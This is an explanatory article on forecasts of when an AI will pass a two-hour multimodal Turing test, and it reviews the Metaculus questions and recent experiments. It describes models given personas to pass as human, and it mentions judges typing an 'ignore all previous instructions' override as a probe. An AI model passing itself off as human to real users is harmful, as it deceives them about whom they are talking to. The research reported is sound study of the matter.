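# When will a powerful multimodal AI pass a Turing-style test? The forecasts and their track record

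## What is being forecast, and how to read a forecast of a date

The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. A judge exchanges messages with a machine, and usually with a human too, and tries to tell the machine from the human. The mathematician Alan Turing described the test in a 1950 paper on whether machines can think, and predicted how well computers would do at it in about fifty years. People have made predictions ever since, sometimes with money at stake. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, for example, bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029.

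Since 2020, much of this forecasting has taken place on Metaculus, an online platform whose users put probabilities on future events. The site combines their forecasts into a "community prediction". About 1,900 people have forecast on question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (the "general AI question"). Its conditions include a long Turing test in which the participants exchange pictures and sound as well as text.

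Three dates are easy to confuse: when an AI system becomes able to pass, when somebody tests it and publishes the result, and when the platform declares the question settled. Months or years may separate them. A laboratory could have a system that would pass a two-hour test and never find out, because a proper test requires patient judges, willing human participants and money, and a company can sell its product without one.

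### What makes a Turing test easy or hard

Turing started from a party game, which *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. A judge communicates only in writing with a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the judge. Turing then replaced the man with a machine, with a human as its rival, and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as before. His pass mark therefore depended on how often the judge was wrong in the original game and was not a fixed percentage. In a 1952 radio discussion, he described a simpler version in which a jury questions a single contestant that may be a human or a computer.

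Turing predicted in his 1950 paper that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. He set no time limit for the test itself, but organisers have since treated both numbers as rules. This is one reason headlines about machines "passing the Turing test" refer to such different achievements.

The length of a test matters because a judge needs time to catch a slip. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute games in which each judge talked to a human and a machine at once. The median game had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes. At that pace, a two-hour conversation would have about 230 messages, and the machine would have to keep its invented life consistent throughout. Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and found that their judges wanted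 more than five minutes. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that success in quick online versions shows only that developers can tune a machine for a very simple test at which human judges are poor.

The number of participants matters too. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) gives the traditional names, "parallel-paired" for the version with a judge, a human and a machine, and "viva voce" for the one-to-one version. Jones and Bergen give two reasons to think the three-party version is harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine directly with a real person, whereas a judge in a one-to-one test can only compare it with their idea of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is a machine, so cannot make the mistake of calling both human. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a larger test that mixes several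 humans with several AIs.

The difficulty of the test also depends on the people who take part. Turing said in 1952 that the jurors "should not be expert" about machines, and most experimenters have followed that advice by using students or paid online volunteers as judges, which makes the test easier to pass. Judges in the games that Jones and Bergen ran made small talk in 61% of cases. The most successful judges said something bizarre to see how the other party would react, or typed a stock trick such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges thought of these methods, but an expert would start with them. The human participant, or foil, can also help or hinder the judge. The woman in Turing's game tries to help, but players of the online game "Human or Not?" could pretend to be chatbots, as Temtsin and colleagues point out, and a foil who does that gives the machine an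 undeserved win. In an adversarial Turing test, judges try hard to unmask the machine and foils try hard to prove that they are human.

Most tests have used only typed text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) used spoken dialogue instead, and human listeners classified conversations correctly about 73% of the time. A multimodal test, which uses images and audio as well as text, gives a judge more ways to detect a machine. For example, the judge can ask it to comment on a photograph of the judge's desk, or listen for misplaced pauses in its voice. The "Total Turing Test" goes further and requires the machine to have a robot body. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, reserved its gold medal for that version, and nobody won it.

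The last element is the pass threshold, where small technical choices can change the result. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges pick it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. That standard is easier to meet in a small experiment. In one of their two samples, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games with only minimal instructions. That is 42%, which was not significantly below 50%, so the model passed. It would have failed if it had won at the same rate over twice as many games. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing never set a 50% mark, and they score the machine against how often a man succeeds in passing for a woman.

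### The general AI question and two others

The general AI question combines a hard version of the test with three other tasks. A copy on the prediction market Manifold, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, preserves the older wording, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves part of the Metaculus page as it stood on 15 March 2026. The conditions are as follows.

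The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app. Judges are told to ask "interesting and difficult questions" that favour the humans and to expose the computer. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. The criteria set no pass mark or minimum number of judges and do not require the judges to be experts, so much depends on the administrators' opinion.

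The AI must be able to control a robot well enough to autonomously assemble a model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or equivalent, from instructions written for people. The question allows for "appropriate actuators", so the AI does not need to come with its own robotic hardware.

The system must show broad knowledge on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled from 57 subjects. The older text on Manifold requires at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average, but the newer copy at Longterm Wiki keeps only the 90% average. A system that averaged 92% but scored 60% in one subject would meet this requirement under the newer text but not the older one.

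The system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises also from Hendrycks and colleagues. The measure is "top-1 strict accuracy", which means the system may generate only one program for each problem, and that program must pass every test case.

All four abilities must belong to one unified system. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on a knowledge question, or report on its progress and name the parts while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of separate specialist programs behind a shared interface.

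The older text gives three ways to settle the question: a direct demonstration of everything required, a credible statement by the developers that their system could do it, even if nobody has run the test, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Whichever comes first counts. The recorded date is the day the developers or others first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the verdict comes much later, so forecasters are predicting the date of an announcement. They have argued over several of these conditions, and the arguments affect the date.

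Metaculus opened an easier question a few months earlier, number 3479, on the first "weakly general" AI. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its original wording. It lists feats that are easy for a typical college-educated person, whereas the general AI question lists feats that "at least some humans" can complete. The system must pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal. According to Temtsin and colleagues, that meant fooling half the judges in a three-party text conversation. Loebner contests lasted between 5 and 25 minutes. The system must also score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages. Finally, it must learn the 1980s video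 game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus question 11861, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), is the one that covers the Turing test alone. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours of communication with the judges. "Informed" means that every judge and human foil has an expert-level understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that they all make a good-faith effort to defeat the machine. A related Manifold market, *AGI When?*, borrows some of this language, with the rationale that such a test should be extremely hard for a machine that lacks common sense, wide knowledge or skill at deception.

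| | Weakly general AI question (3479) | General AI question (5121) | Question 11861 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 2020 | August 2020 | July 2022 |
| Turing test | Text only, Loebner silver type | Two hours, adversarial, with text, images and audio | Two hours or more, adversarial, any media that allow natural language |
| Judges | No expertise required | Instructed to ask hard questions; no expertise required | Experts on AI, as are the foils |
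| Pass rule | Half the judges fooled | None stated | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the foils |
| Other feats | Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics, Montezuma's Revenge | Model car, MMLU, APPS | None |

The pass rule of question 11861 is more lenient than it looks. With five human foils, 20% is one person, so the machine passes if at least half the judges rank it as more human than at least one foil. If the machine were indistinguishable from the humans, judges would rank all six at random and it would avoid last place 83% of the time, but the rule requires only 50%. With a single foil, the rule becomes the familiar 50% standard. The difficulty of the test depends almost entirely on who the judges and foils are and how long they have.

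The general AI question requires four achievements, so its date depends on the slowest of them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four an 80% chance of being within reach by some year. If the four are independent, the chance of having them all by then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If either all four are within reach or none is, the chance is 80%. It can never exceed the chance of the least likely achievement. A machine might pass the Turing part years before any machine assembles the model Ferrari, and the general AI question would stay open until then. Its date is therefore not a direct forecast of the Turing test, although people often quote it as one.

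### Medians, quartiles and the curve behind them

A forecaster answers one of these questions with a probability curve rather than a single date. For each date, the curve gives the chance that the event will have happened by then. This cumulative curve starts near zero and never falls, but it may not reach 100% within the range of dates the question allows. In February 2025, for example, the community prediction on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 1.7% chance to dates after December 2199.

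Three points on the curve usually stand in for the whole. The lower quartile is the date by which the event has a 25% chance of having happened, the median the date by which it has a 50% chance, and the upper quartile the date by which it has a 75% chance. In the second half of 2026 a Metaculus listing gave the general AI question a median of 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. Those three dates cut the future into four stretches with a quarter of the probability in each:

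| Period | Chance that the date falls in it | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 26 March 2028 | 25% | – |
| 26 March 2028 to 8 November 2030 | 25% | about 9.5% |
| 8 November 2030 to October 2036 | 25% | about 4% |
| After October 2036, or never | 25% | – |

The second stretch lasts a little over two and a half years and the third nearly six, so the curve is steep at first and then flattens into a long tail.

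If the probability is spread evenly within each interval, which is a rough but usable assumption, a forecast like this gives only about a 9% chance that the date falls in 2030. Newspapers tend to report it as "experts predict AI by 2030", but someone who took 2030 as the predicted year would be wrong about ten times in eleven, even if the forecast were sound. On the same assumption, the chance of the event by the end of 2028 is about 32%, a figure far more useful than the median to a government or company planning for that year.

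The median is also often confused with the most likely date and the mean. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely date, where the curve climbs most steeply, usually comes before the median. The mean comes after it, because a few very late possibilities pull the mean later. If a forecast has a median of 2030 and a tenth of its probability moves from 2040 to 2100, the mean rises by six years and the median doesn't change. Manifold's copy of the general AI question reports an "expected" value of 2036.38, which is a mean, so the gap between it and a Metaculus median doesn't measure how far the two crowds disagree.

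The median of a forecast moves later as time passes without the event, even if forecasters learn nothing else. Suppose that 26 March 2028 arrives, no general AI has appeared, and forecasters have no other reason to change their minds. The quarter of the probability that fell before that date is gone, and the rest has to be scaled up to total 100%. The new median is the date at which the old curve stood at 62.5%, halfway in probability between the old median and the old upper quartile. That date is around 2033, about three years later than the old median, although nobody has become more pessimistic about the technology. If a median stays still while the years go by, forecasters have been growing more optimistic.

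### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasters are well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. When they forecast dates, over many questions, about a quarter of the events should happen before the lower quartile, half between the quartiles, and a quarter after the upper quartile.

Sharpness is a different property. A forecast is sharp if it is narrow, which one can measure without waiting for the outcome. In June 2026 the quartiles that Metaculus showed for the general AI question were March 2029 and June 2041, about twelve years apart. In the later listing they were eight and a half years apart. The community's forecast had become narrower as well as earlier. This doesn't show that it had become more accurate, since a crowd can reach a narrow range through mutual persuasion as easily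 as through sound reasoning.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose twenty of a hundred yes-or-no questions turn out "yes". Somebody who answers 20% to every question is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped identify which twenty. *Metaculus Q4 AI benchmarking bots are closing the gap* reports that in a tournament Metaculus ran between forecasting programs and professional human forecasters, the best program and the professionals were both well calibrated. The professionals were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities to the things that happened and lower ones to the things that did not. Scoring formulas reward both calibration and this ability to distinguish between outcomes.

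Calibration also takes many outcomes to establish. If the events a forecaster rates at 70% happen only 60% of the time, it takes about 170 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. The general AI question will have one outcome, and related questions on the site will not add independent ones, because a surprise in AI research would affect them all.

Forecasts of dates are also easy to misjudge because, in any given year, the only questions with known answers are those whose events have already happened. Suppose there are twenty questions in 2026, each with a median forecast of 2030. Any that have already settled did so earlier than the median, so anyone who scores only those will conclude that forecasters always expect things too late. A fair check includes the questions that are still open and counts how many of the events had happened by the date at which forecasters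 gave them a 25% chance.

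## Experiments: how well AI systems now pass as human

By 2025 the best AI systems could pass as human in a short typed conversation if someone told them what kind of human to imitate. Systems from the same year failed to pass as human in speech. Nobody appears to have published an attempt at a two-hour test, with or without pictures and sound, so forecasters have to extrapolate from much easier tests.

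### Typed conversations of five and fifteen minutes

The best-known results come from a preprint that Jones and Bergen posted in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version, reports the same five-minute games and adds a longer experiment.

The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to tell apart from the machine. Judges could send messages of up to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

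The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two sets of instructions. The short set told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and gave background such as recent news. The longer set added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven models before choosing this persona and these two models. They then ran the test with new participants, so the selection didn't inflate the scores, but the results are still for models and a persona chosen for the task. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

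| Machine | Undergraduates | Online volunteers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. The model could evidently already write like a convincing young person, but it did not work out from the short instructions that it should. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that such models "have the ability to appear human-like" but perhaps less ability to figure out what that would take.

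The experiment included ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. They correctly identified it as the machine 77% of the time, so carelessness alone does not explain their failure to identify GPT-4.5. Oddly, ELIZA still did as well as GPT-4o. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were comparing each party with their own idea of how an AI talks, and a crude program can differ from that idea as much as a person does.

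For the longer experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new volunteers from Prolific and made every game run for the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

The best machine's success rate was 76% in the shorter games and 59% in those that ran ten minutes longer, but the model also changed, so the extra time may not explain the drop. LLaMa gives a cleaner comparison, because the same model played with the same persona against the same kind of volunteer. Its rate fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could easily be chance in samples of about 150 games. More time may have helped the judges a little, but not enough for them to do better than guessing against either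 modern model.

### Two tests without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result, with judges correctly telling the human from the machine in 36 of 37 games. They ran the games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, put the judge and the human foil in separate rooms, and let the judge talk for as long as they liked. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Judges gave their verdict by labelling one laptop "computer" and the other "human".

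Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games of Turing's original man-and-woman version. Judges were right in 16 (43%), and the men fooled them in the other 21. The machine fooled judges once in its own games. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of machines passing the test are premature, and suggest that the result may extend to other language models.

The third experiment took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) preregistered their prediction that the machine, ChatGPT 5.2, would fail. Finnish makes up a small share of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. The judge typed a question, saw the foil's and the machine's answers appear together, guessed which was human and gave a reason. After at least three such questions, the judge gave a final verdict.

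The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which is about what guessing would produce. Their reasoning helps explain this result, as 16 judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 guesses, only 2 of which were right. The judges did not know that the model could write colloquial Finnish well. They did better when they asked about memories and feelings, or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

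Jones and Bergen wrote the persona themselves, but Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It produced a casual Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who forgets details, dodges some questions and avoids lists. The gap Bergen described between being able to seem human and knowing how to do it had therefore narrowed by 2026, although a person still had to ask the model for the prompt.

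Thirty-six games are too few to show much more than that the judges were not good at the task. With undecided verdicts excluded, the data are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 67%. A model that judges could identify 65% of the time would have had about a 50% probability of passing under Segersven and Henttonen's rule, which required only that accuracy not differ significantly from chance. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each because every participant was also answering someone else's questions at the same time. Judges therefore had only short conversations to read, even though the longest games approached the two hours in the forecasting question.

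### Why the results differ

The experiments' different pass marks do not explain their disagreement. GPT-4-Turbo, which judges caught 36 times in 37, fails by any standard. If the man-and-woman result from New Zealand carried over to the American participants, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 with a persona would also pass by the man-and-woman standard. Judges were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 41% against GPT-5, compared with 43% against the men.

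Temtsin and colleagues put much of the blame on the five-minute limit, arguing that it rushes the judge and that a machine can use up the time with long answers. Their own data give this argument little support. Their median game against the machine took 12 minutes, less than the 15 that Jones and Bergen allowed in their second experiment. They found no significant link between the length of a game and whether the judge was right, and judges were correct in all four games that ended within five minutes. Those four games show that judges could identify GPT-4-Turbo quickly, but they don't prove that time is irrelevant, because the judges may have stopped early once they recognized the machine.

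The model and its instructions explain more. GPT-4-Turbo is older than both models that passed in San Diego, and other models of its generation also did badly in three-party tests. Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with seven-minute games in which judges caught ChatGPT-4 nine times out of ten, and in San Diego judges caught GPT-4o, without a persona, 79% of the time. The New Zealand prompt gave GPT-4-Turbo an identity as a student at the university, but it specified formal language with grammatical errors added, which is an odd mixture for a student in a chat. It also included an instruction to wait before answering, which a language model can't follow by itself. If the chat software didn't add a pause, the speed of the replies may have been a clue.

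Small differences in writing style can decide whether a machine passes as human. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, 17 people and a set of small, freely available models talked in groups of four for three minutes and then tried to pick out the humans. The people wrote an average of 5.3 words per message, and the machines wrote more than three times as many. The machines also sent far more messages, and the people made about twice as many spelling mistakes. Human participants identified the others with 72% accuracy, although about half of those they named as human were machines. The Finnish experiment removed length as a clue by having the software instruct ChatGPT to match the length of the foil's answer. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that they can't tell how much this helped ChatGPT.

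Results also depend on the participants. Undergraduates in San Diego were better than the online volunteers at identifying every machine, by as much as 20 percentage points for LLaMa. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could ask each other about campus slang or places to have lunch. The New Zealand participants also came from one university, and each played a single supervised game, so they had no reason to rush to another. That may account for some of the difference between 79% accuracy against GPT-4o and 97% against GPT-4-Turbo.

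Researchers still disagree about whether using a persona is fair. Temtsin and colleagues compare the personas in the San Diego group's earlier experiments to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would excuse its ignorance and poor English. Jones and Bergen answer that every machine needs instructions, since a language model without them would admit to being an AI, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model permanently. They add that a trick that only makes a machine plausible is not enough in a three-party test, where the machine has to seem more human than the person in the other chat.

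Jones and Bergen have the stronger argument on whether a machine can pass, since the forecasting questions are about what a system can do, and someone always has to set the system up. But the persona of a shy nineteen-year-old who knows little and dodges questions is suited to a short conversation, because a judge with two hours could keep returning to the questions it avoided.

### Spoken conversation

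There is much less evidence on speech. For *Human or Machine?*, 28 volunteers from ten countries and regions talked in a recording studio with nine voice systems, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each conversation lasted 20 to 60 seconds and was in English or Chinese. The researchers mixed these recordings with conversations between two people, put them into an online game, and asked 397 players whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. By September 2025 the players had made 2,968 judgements.

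Every system failed. Players judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Kimi-K1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best in English.

The experimenters made several choices that helped the machines. They discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI, and evened out the volume and the pauses between speakers. They also removed many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, because the systems could not interrupt naturally. The players could only listen, so they could not test a machine with difficult questions. A system that fails under these conditions would almost certainly fail against a determined judge.

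To find out why the systems failed, the researchers asked trained raters to score the conversations on 18 features. The systems did nearly as well as people on logical coherence and on remembering what the other speaker had said. They failed on delivery. Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. They also agreed too eagerly. When told of a plan to spend five days travelling around Korea, a system might reply "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" Reasoning ability seemed to make no difference, although only four of the systems had scores on a common test of reasoning about audio.

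These results are an imperfect guide to the general AI question because participants in its test send audio files, so a machine could prepare a clip instead of answering live. The researchers also used text-to-speech programs to produce whole conversations from written scripts, and players judged the second speaker to be human up to 38% of the time. That was higher than the rate for any of the nine live systems but well below the rate for real people.

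The systems also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and no newer voice test of this kind seems to have appeared. Their failure is good evidence that no system of that time could have passed a multimodal test, but weak evidence about systems at the end of 2026. There is even less evidence on images, because none of the experiments described here let a judge send a photograph and ask about it, or ask to be sent one.

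### Why 73% is not the same as indistinguishable

If a judge truly cannot tell a machine from a person, the judge will be right half the time whatever method they use. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human 73% of the time, so it beat the human foils, but it also differed from them in a way the judges misinterpreted. A judge who went against their first impression in every game would have been right 73% of the time. Reversing every answer changes a judge's accuracy from *a* to 1 − *a*, and the two are equal only at 50%.

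Judges could quickly learn to reverse their guesses. If a judge with typical instincts played ten games against this persona and heard the right answer after each, there would be about a 90% chance of the judge being wrong more often than right. That would strongly suggest to the judge that the chattier, slangier party is the machine. Reversing guesses would work only against the same sort of machine, though. It would lower accuracy against ELIZA, and a developer could counter it by changing the persona. Against GPT-5 in the fifteen-minute games, it would have raised accuracy only from 41% to 59%.

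Jones and Bergen discuss this difficulty and reply that people differ too. If two humans competed, judges might consistently prefer one of them, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 seemed human, but it doesn't make the model indistinguishable from the humans it competed against. Judges in an adversarial test will look for any reliable difference, including one in the machine's favour.

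Human and machine replies could still differ even if the score were exactly 50%. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether computer programs could pick out the human in 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games in San Diego. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89% of the time when it saw only the replies of the human foil and the machine. The original human judges had been right in 55% of the same games.

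| Who chose | Correct when the machine had no persona | Correct when it had a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

The persona misled the language-model judges as well as the human ones, although the models' accuracy stayed above 50%. GPTZero did better because it detects statistical patterns in word choice and does not assess whether the speaker seems like a plausible student. It caught ELIZA, which does not write like a language model, only 59% of the time. Hager and colleagues caution that their best language-model judges were released after the models they judged, and may have been trained on similar text.

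A detector may rely on patterns that no person could notice, so its success doesn't show that a better human judge would also succeed. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,920 online volunteers a short story and two written answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-5. The volunteers were right roughly 65% of the time when asked to find the machine's answer and 55% when asked to find the human's. A simple statistical model could separate the two kinds of answer about 92% of the time using features visible to a reader, such as punctuation, typing errors and repetition.

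The volunteers gave a lot of weight to length, which had been the best clue for spotting GPT-4 but no longer helped with GPT-5. When the task was to find the machine's answer, people who often used chatbots gave more weight to the clues that still worked. GPT-5 had no instructions to imitate a person in this experiment, and a model with such instructions would be harder to catch. Still, Zhao and colleagues give some reason to think that practised judges would do better than those who have taken part so far.

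Other evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. In the speech experiment, the players most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. Jones and Bergen found no link, in any of their experiments, between accuracy and either knowledge of language models or how often people used chatbots. But they compared ordinary participants with one another, and left recruiting experts, offering prizes for accuracy and training people with feedback to future work.

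### How far these tests are from the two-hour one

Jones and Bergen also leave tests of "an hour or multiple hours" to later research. Their games last fifteen minutes, while the general AI question requires two hours, and only an experiment could show how machines would do over the full length. Up to fifteen minutes, there is little evidence that judges do better with more time. Hager and colleagues found no steady relation between the number of turns in a transcript and the chance of a correct answer. A two-hour conversation might be different in kind, because the judge could check an early story against a late one, or set a long task and watch how the other party goes about it. It might also be much like eight short conversations in a row, in which case a machine with a good memory would have little trouble.

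Most of the judges so far have been ordinary people with no special reason to win, and Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science students. A test that Segersven ran with another colleague among rock climbers suggests what judges with special knowledge can detect. The model knew the climbers' slang and the facts of the sport, but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

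Passing an easy version of the test is necessary for passing the hard one, but not sufficient. The typed experiments show that machines can pass an easy version, and how much further they have to go depends on the differences in this table.

| Test | Length | Judges | Medium | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general AI question | Two hours | Under instructions to ask hard questions that expose the machine | Text, images and audio | None stated |
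| Jones and Bergen, short games | 5 minutes | Undergraduates and online volunteers | Text | Picked as human at a rate not significantly below 50% |
| Jones and Bergen, long games | 15 minutes | Online volunteers | Text | The same |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit; 14 minutes on average | University members with no background in computing | Text | Judges wrong as often as when a man imitates a woman |
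| Segersven and Henttonen | No limit; about five questions | Volunteers from a Finnish university's participant list | Text | Accuracy not significantly different from chance |
| *Human or Machine?* | Recordings of 20 to 60 seconds | Online players, who could only listen | Speech | Taken for human more than half the time |
| *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* | 3 minutes, in groups of four | 17 participants, mostly from computing | Text | None stated |
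| Zhao and colleagues | One written answer | Online volunteers | Text | None; measured accuracy only |

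## What prediction platforms say in late 2026

In November or early December 2026, the community prediction on Metaculus's general AI question was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. Metaculus showed no quartiles beside that date. In the slightly older listing, the median was 8 November 2030 and the quartiles were more than eight years apart. The range is probably still about that wide.

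In the same Metaculus listing, from between July and October 2026, the weakly general AI question had about 1,800 forecasters and a median of 3 September 2027. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, which has now passed, and the upper quartile was 1 November 2029. A past date can still be right if an existing system already qualifies. If none does, removing the probability on past dates moves the median to about the end of 2028.

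Metaculus question 11861, on the long test with expert judges, has far fewer forecasters. The latest available figure, from October 2025, is a median of 10 May 2029 from 175 forecasters.

The platforms' forecasts differ on the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, in which three judges would each hold two-hour typed conversations with a machine and three humans. On Metaculus, the community prediction for *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) was 85% in late October 2025. On Manifold, the main market on the bet implied a 54% chance in about June 2026.

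| Question | Platform | Latest forecast | Quartiles | Participants | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | Metaculus | 15 April 2030 | March 2028 and October 2036, from the older listing | 1,900 | November or early December 2026 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 and November 2029 | 1,800 | July to October 2026 |
| Question 11861 | Metaculus | 10 May 2029 | November 2026 and October 2033 | 175 | October 2025 |
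| The bet, before 2030 | Metaculus | 85% | – | 525 | October 2025 |
| The bet, by the end of 2029 | Manifold | 54% | – | 985 | About June 2026 |
| High-quality Turing test | Manifold | Mean of 2046, which is unreliable | – | 1,100 | May 2026 |

Forecasts on related questions can be inconsistent. Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median of 357 forecasters in the Metaculus listing was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the listing's median for the general AI question. Taken at face value, the three forecasts put superintelligence before a system that can hold a two-hour conversation and build a model Ferrari, as the general AI question requires. This comparison is rough, because medians don't add up exactly and the questions drew different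 numbers of forecasters.

### How each platform produces its number

Metaculus doesn't pay users for correct forecasts on these questions. Users compete for scores and reputation, and each person's forecast counts once, regardless of their confidence or wealth.

Metaculus's community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts. It keeps each user's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√*n*. The newest forecasts that together carry half the weight number about 60 on a question with 1,900 forecasts, 30 on one with 525, and 16 or 17 on one with 175. The large totals on the site therefore overstate how many people determine the current number. Because the weights depend on rank, not age, the "recent" forecasts on a quiet question may be many months old.

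Metaculus takes a weighted average of everyone's probability curves for a question about a date, but uses the weighted median of their probabilities for a yes-or-no question. The median can hide the views of a large minority. If forecasters with 60% of the weight answer 90% and the rest answer 20%, the median is 90%, while the weighted average is 62%.

Manifold's users trade in mana, which the site calls "play money". New users receive 1,000 mana. A "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.54 mana corresponds to a probability of 54%. Traders who disagree with the price can buy "yes" or "no" shares, which moves the price towards their estimate. People who bet more have more influence on the price, and in principle those who are often right accumulate more mana to bet with.

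Kalshi and Polymarket work on the same principle, but with real money. A contract pays $1 if the event happens. In an example from Fortune, an election contract might drop to 40 cents after a scandal, implying a chance of about 40%. The risk of losing money gives traders a reason to be careful, but bet limits can prevent a well-informed trader from correcting a price. A 2024 Kalshi filing with its US regulator gives the example of a limit of 25,000 one-dollar contracts per member.

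*Timeline* (2026), an online overview of AI predictions, describes a Goodheart Labs dashboard that combines Kalshi's prices with forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold. On 23 May 2026 the dashboard showed general AI arriving in 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. Some of its inputs are about general AI and others are only about Turing tests, so the combined figure isn't a forecast of any one event. It also doesn't show what the real-money traders thought.

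### Long waits and thin trading

All these methods work best on questions that settle soon. On Metaculus, a careless forecast about 2030 brings its author no penalty for years, and question 11861 can stay open until 2100. On a market, a trader's stake is tied up until the question settles.

Suppose an event three years away has a 60% chance of happening, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Unless the exchange pays interest on stakes, a "yes" contract that pays $1 is worth about 53 cents to that trader, because 0.60 divided by 1.04³ is 0.53. By the same calculation, a "no" contract is worth about 36 cents. The trader will buy "yes" below 53 cents and "no" when "yes" costs more than 64 cents. Between those prices, a range that widens with a longer wait, the price can be wrong by several points without anyone having a reason to correct it.

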